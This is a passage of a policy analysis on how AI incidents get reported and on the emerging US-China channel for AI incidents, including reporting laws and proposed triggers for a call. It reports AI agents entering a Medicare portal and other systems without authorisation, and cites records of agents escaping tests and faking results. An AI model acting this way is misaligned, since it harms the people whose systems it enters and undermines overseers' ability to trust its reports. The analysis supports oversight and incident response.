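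Searching old records for incidents is slow and expensive compared with noticing them as they happen. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents, according to Information Age, and in the week before the hearing it said it was spending over $500,000 a day reviewing past activity. The known incidents probably understate how long detection takes, because they exclude those that nobody has found. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Only a few of these have dates detailed enough to show where time was lost.

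None of these incidents became a crisis between states. Australia's signals intelligence agency contacted OpenAI's local staff, and the prime minister phoned Altman. The incidents offer some evidence of how companies and governments reach each other, but little evidence of whether two governments would answer each other's calls, particularly if they were rivals and one suspected an attack.

### Would publicity or a legal duty have done as much?

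Publicity probably helped detect incidents in ways that a contact list could not. After Hugging Face disclosed the attack and OpenAI admitted its part, both OpenAI and Anthropic searched their records for similar cases, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach that way. Reuters forced the disclosure of the German wiki incident. But publicity depends on an outsider finding out or a company choosing to speak. It also did not identify the agents in July. Hugging Face's post prompted OpenAI to ask about its own data, but the alert of 19 July led OpenAI to its agents.

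Deadlines for publication would have helped less in the worst cases. Under the framework it announced with its six reports, OpenAI aims to publish simple incidents within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Twelve business days from 12 August would have ended on 28 August, about two weeks before the email to Services Australia. But complex cases have no fixed deadline, and the Hugging Face incident would have been one of them, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare breach might have been another, since it affected an outside party.

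A legal duty is a more serious alternative to an agreement, because it applies to the company directly. If Australian law had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, and OpenAI had obeyed, the 29-day delay would have been at most three days. That would have saved most of the time an agreement could have saved, without any arrangement between governments. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure because it would set clear expectations. Australia was still considering such a duty at the time of the hearing, so in this case a voluntary deadline could have been in place sooner.

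A reporting law would not by itself have shortened the response inside Services Australia. The company could have met a 72-hour deadline by sending the same email to the same inbox, and the agency's staff could have taken the same five and a half days to close the portal. To save that time, the law would have had to name a desk staffed at night and at weekends, and the agency would have needed a rule for taking a system offline before it finished checking the report.

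## What governments have agreed on AI incidents so far

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create a dedicated line for communicating about AI incidents. They had no such line at the time of the Medicare breach, which OpenAI took a month to report to a friendly government. If the agent had entered a Chinese hospital network instead, the news would have had to reach a rival government without one.

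### Two texts from one summit

After China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own list of results. Both lists announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The American list is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese one is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text beside the Chinese State Council's, which has the same wording as Xinhua's.

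| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Military memorandum on crisis communication | Not among the published highlights | To be concluded "as soon as possible" |

Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) lists the highlights, reprinting the fact sheet's points. Mint's *US, China set up AI dialogue* also cites the Chinese side's account as the source for the military memorandum.

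There are two names because President Trump dislikes the word "artificial". He thinks it makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording and that all parties could seek consensus on the question, according to a statement in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

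No incident so far, including the attack on Hugging Face, would qualify as a "superintelligence" incident as researchers use the word. Trump evidently uses it to mean AI in general, so the difference is probably harmless. But a duty officer needs a trigger that means the same thing in both languages, and the governments have not yet agreed on a name for the technology.

The channel is almost certainly non-binding, because neither text contains the word "shall", a clause on entry into force or a provision for disputes. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

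### What the texts leave open

The White House gave no date for the US-China channel on AI incidents to start working. *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a report from the Greek technology publication InfoCom, says it also remained unclear which incidents would justify a call and what each side would disclose.

The closest thing to a trigger for notification comes from the preparatory talks. On 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed a way to notify each other of major AI incidents that reach the level of national security, according to *中美同意建立AI对话机制*, a report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. Someone has to judge whether an incident is that serious before one government notifies the other. A break-in at one hospital might not seem like a national-security matter on the first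 night, when a call would help most.

A little more is public about contacts. China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* that Bessent and He lead the dialogue, which is part of the two countries' trade consultations, and that they have already held a first session. Both men have enough authority to decide quickly, but they are no substitute for an office staffed overnight, and the ministry did not name an office that would take calls about incidents. Governments have good reason to keep the telephone number secret, but much less reason to withhold the name of the responsible agency, because companies and hospitals need to know whom to tell.

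The trade negotiators meet often, so they can settle details without arranging a separate summit. But if the same officials end up running the incident channel, a tariff dispute could interrupt it. In September the governments extended their trade truce by only two months beyond its 10 November expiry, according to Mint.

Existing communication lines between the U.S. and Chinese governments are poorly suited to AI incidents. logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* explains that the people on them lack the expertise to judge how serious an AI incident is, and that the two governments have no shared definitions to fall back on. The telephone link between the defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, whereas under the sample arrangement the first call goes out within one hour. Calls on existing lines have also gone unanswered when relations were bad.

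### Three years to reach an announcement

The US and China first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI at Woodside, near San Francisco, in 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping seemed serious about an emergency channel. At a follow-up meeting in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned to US export controls, according to four people who attended. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

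Interest in a channel between the American and Chinese governments revived in the spring of 2026, when both were alarmed by the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems. Before Trump visited Beijing in May, a senior American official said it was still undecided what form a channel would take and how formal it would be.

The announcement came almost three years after the first talks and about four months after Trump's May visit. The US and the Soviet Union agreed on their binding hotline memorandum in only six months, so the AI channel was not quick to agree even without legal obligation. Much of the delay came from a disagreement over whether AI was dangerous enough to need a channel, which would have delayed a binding agreement just as long. The pace since May suggests that governments can agree on informal texts quickly once both sides want them, although two alarmed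 governments might have signed a binding executive agreement in the same four months.

China had also hoped for something broader. Asked whether the new mechanism reflected American thinking more than Chinese, a foreign ministry spokesman said that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, but that China was willing to keep talking to the US directly. Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？* also reports that Reuters and *The New York Times* saw the narrow focus on warnings and crisis communication as closer to the American approach. That focus may have helped the two governments agree on a phone line, since they didn't first have to settle how the world should govern AI.

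### November 2026

Defence officials from the two countries discussed crisis communication in a working group on 2 and 3 November. Their memorandum on the subject might eventually cover incidents involving military AI, such as an uncrewed boat behaving unexpectedly near a warship, but China's published sentence about it does not mention AI.

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit group, that the two countries were establishing a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious AI incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from Russia's state news agency, Sputnik. The channel was therefore probably not working yet, more than six weeks after the summit. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. These exchanges could help the channel indirectly,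 because engineers who have compared test methods would more easily understand each other's descriptions of an incident.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

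The understanding is a rule for dealing with an AI system, whereas the incident channel concerns how governments deal with each other. It could matter in a crisis, because a person who can refuse a machine's recommendation has a chance to stop an escalation. Its effect depends largely on what "involved" means, since the word covers both an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets and one who spends an hour checking it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear rules on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

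The US and China had made a narrower and firmer promise in Peru in November 2024, when they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Both governments put a version of this in writing. A military can turn a written sentence into orders and training. That is hard to do with an understanding known from a television interview, and it is even harder for the other side to complain that such an understanding has been broken.

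Public information about November does not confirm whether the incident channel has started working, whether the militaries have finished their memorandum, or whether the AI dialogue held its promised second session. The Korea Times thought the White House's phrase "next exchange" referred to the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, in which case there may have been no separate session of officials. In September the two leaders said they intended to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida, planned for December, but no result on AI incidents from that meeting has been confirmed either.

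### Which incidents should count

Experts who spoke to VOA before the Shenzhen summit disagreed about what should prompt a call. Paul Triolo, a technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said one likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the governments to focus on incidents that cause major physical damage or economic loss, for example if an AI agent accidentally attacked a hospital's network and forced the hospital to close.

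In the hospital case, Triolo's trigger would apply at the first improper login, and Chan's only once the hospital had stopped working, which could be days later. Both the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach would have met Triolo's trigger if the victims had been Chinese, while neither would clearly have met Chan's. But Chan's trigger would produce far fewer calls. OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents, and if a desk passed on every one, the other side would soon stop paying attention.

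Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. This distinction is useful for planning a response but a poor basis for deciding whether to call, because the affected side usually can't tell in the first hours which kind of incident it faces. She also suggests that the message should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. This is easier to apply because a duty officer can check which system an agent has entered without knowing why it is there.

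The governments could combine these proposals by allowing calls between technical desks over an improper login, calls between ministers only for serious harm, and calls between presidents for anything that involves nuclear command. These levels are close to those in the sample arrangement and would keep most false alarms away from senior officials.

### How much the relationship will bear

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that the current US-China relationship allows. He said at a panel discussion that VOA covered that the US leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still sees value in dialogue for understanding the risks and building some confidence.

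Trump's remarks support McGuire's view. After the September summit he said the US did not want to merge its AI programme with China's, according to Lianhe Zaobao. In Shenzhen he opposed any "globalist regulation" that might control or stifle the technology, though he added that it needed watching. An incident channel is compatible with these positions because it limits nobody's research. Default actions would be harder to reconcile with them. If the US promised in advance to ask an American company to suspend its agent whenever a Chinese desk requested it, Washington might see that as the kind of control Trump rejects.

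Rivals also have reasons to withhold the details that make a call useful. An honest account of an incident may reveal what an unreleased model can do, or which weakness it exploited. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but how long it lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Under the sample arrangement, callers are asked for facts, such as network addresses, that would identify the agent without describing the model behind it.

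Kelly, Mishra and Murphy recommend that Washington and Beijing make a habit of talking. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body for such talks, based partly on the talks about safety at sea that the US and Chinese militaries began in 1998. They find that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value in them.

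Regular meetings would let officials learn each other's names and procedures before an emergency, and could keep definitions up to date as AI agents change. A routine can also make it awkward to stop talking, though the maritime talks are a mixed precedent. China cancelled them in August 2022, when it also suspended the hotline, and they resumed only in 2024.

Private experts can keep some contact going in such periods. Two weeks before the Beijing summit in May, three Americans, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (*Ahead of Beijing*, 2026), travelled to China to discuss loss of control with their counterparts. They could test ideas without committing either government, but they couldn't have asked anyone to suspend an agent.

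### A channel carries only what governments know

If the portal that OpenAI's agent entered had been Chinese, and the US-China channel had been working perfectly on 12 August, the US government would still have had nothing to pass on, because OpenAI had not told it about the incident. At best, such a channel would have saved the day and a half that OpenAI's email went unread, or about 5% of the time between when the company discovered the incident and when its email was first read.

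Triolo told VOA that each government would first need rules at home obliging its big AI developers to tell it when something serious goes wrong. The two sides could then settle how grave an incident must be before one informs the other, and they would probably need technical staff to handle the work. The reporting threshold for companies should be lower than the one for governments, because a government can easily discard a minor report but can't pass on a serious incident that a company never reported.

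Companies already have some binding duties to report incidents, although legislators did not design these as an international channel. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, and has a separate 24-hour rule for imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which sets a 72-hour limit, takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to comply with the Act, sets deadlines of two to 15 days.

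These deadlines are much shorter than the 29 days OpenAI took, but they help only if the law requires the incident to be reported. Most of SB 53's categories require death or injury, so a developer whose agent had quietly copied records from a Chinese hospital might not have to report it. The incident could fall under another category if the agent had deceived its developer in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe, but few engineers would want to make that judgment on the first night.

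The reports may also go to the wrong place. California's emergency office can pass a report to the federal government, but the law doesn't require it to. A California official would have to recognise that a hospital in China was at risk and know which federal agency could contact the Chinese government. European reports go mainly to the EU's AI Office, which has no part in the US-China channel.

China has had shorter reporting deadlines for cyber incidents since November 2025. Network operators generally have four hours to report a serious incident, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. The rules mainly cover organisations whose own networks are affected. A large Chinese hospital that suffered an incident might therefore alert its government within hours, while a Chinese AI company whose agent had broken into an American hospital might have no clear duty to report it.

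The channel could still be useful before the laws improve, because either government may learn of an incident from the victim and call the other, which can then question the company. In the Hugging Face case, such a call on 13 July might have led OpenAI to its agents a week sooner. A call would not have helped with the Medicare breach, because the victim did not know about it for months.

### The White House accord

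On 29 September, four days after Xi left Washington, Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. He called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

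Better internal controls might help a company detect incidents sooner, and an auditor might notice that the company had kept one to itself, but neither requires the company to report an incident within a fixed time. State laws do, and they can punish a company that doesn't comply. In California, the fine is up to $1 million per violation. For a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, a public finding that it broke the law matters more than the fine.

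The accord has one advantage over the state laws, which is that it connects the companies with the federal government, which speaks to China. The signatories could fill the gap between the companies and the government's channel to China, without waiting for Congress, by adding a promise to notify a named federal desk within 24 hours of discovering that an agent had entered a foreign system. Some might break the promise when keeping it would be embarrassing. But early notice often does a company little harm and spares it worse publicity later, as OpenAI found in Australia.

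### The network of AI safety institutes

Triolo suggested that the technical staff for a US-China channel could work through existing AI safety institutions. Governments set up a network of these institutions in November 2024 and later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

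The network's founding statement lists research, testing, guidance and inclusion as its areas of work, and gives it no role in responding to incidents. Members have run joint tests of AI models, including agents, so their staff know each other and can read the same technical evidence, which would help in attributing an incident. But an evaluation institute usually has no overnight staff and no power to give companies orders. Governments may also forget to involve it, as Australia's government did for the first nine days after OpenAI's email.

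China is not a founding member, so the network could not replace the bilateral channel, but it might supplement it. If an American AI agent broke into hospitals in five member countries, a shared list of duty contacts would save each government from having to find the right person in the others. The members could agree on such a list without changing the network's purpose much.

### What each arrangement contains

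The table compares what is publicly known about each text or body with the parts of a complete arrangement.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Contact | Deadline | Default action | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China incident channel | "Incidents", undefined | Leaders of the dialogue named, no desk | None published | None published | None published |
| US-China military memorandum | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
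| Understanding on human control | None | None | None | None | None |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Defined | EU AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code | Left to the company | None specified |
| SB 53 (California) | Defined, mostly by harm | State emergency office | 24 hours or 15 days | Left to the company | None specified |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Defined | State office | 72 hours | Left to the company | None specified |
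| White House accord | None reported | Overseer promised | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Network of AI safety institutes | None | Member institutes | None | None | Joint tests of models, not of a response |

The laws for companies have the most complete entries, but they only require reports to the company's own regulator. The US-China channel is meant for communication between the two countries, but its public description omits almost everything a duty officer would need. Unpublished annexes may contain some of it. The governments would have good reasons to keep contact details secret, but companies can't act on a reporting trigger they don't know about.

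None of the arrangements gives governments a known default action. If an official in Beijing called about an AI agent tomorrow, the American who took the call would have to work out whom to ask, under what authority and how urgently. Agreeing in advance to pass on a request for suspension would be politically harder than naming a point of contact, particularly if each government suspects the other of wanting to slow it down.

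Rehearsal would be easier to add. Once each government has named a contact desk, the two can exchange test calls without disclosing anything about their models or deciding which incidents count. A test call at night would show whether the person who answers can reach an engineer at an AI company. If not, the governments could fix that before an incident.
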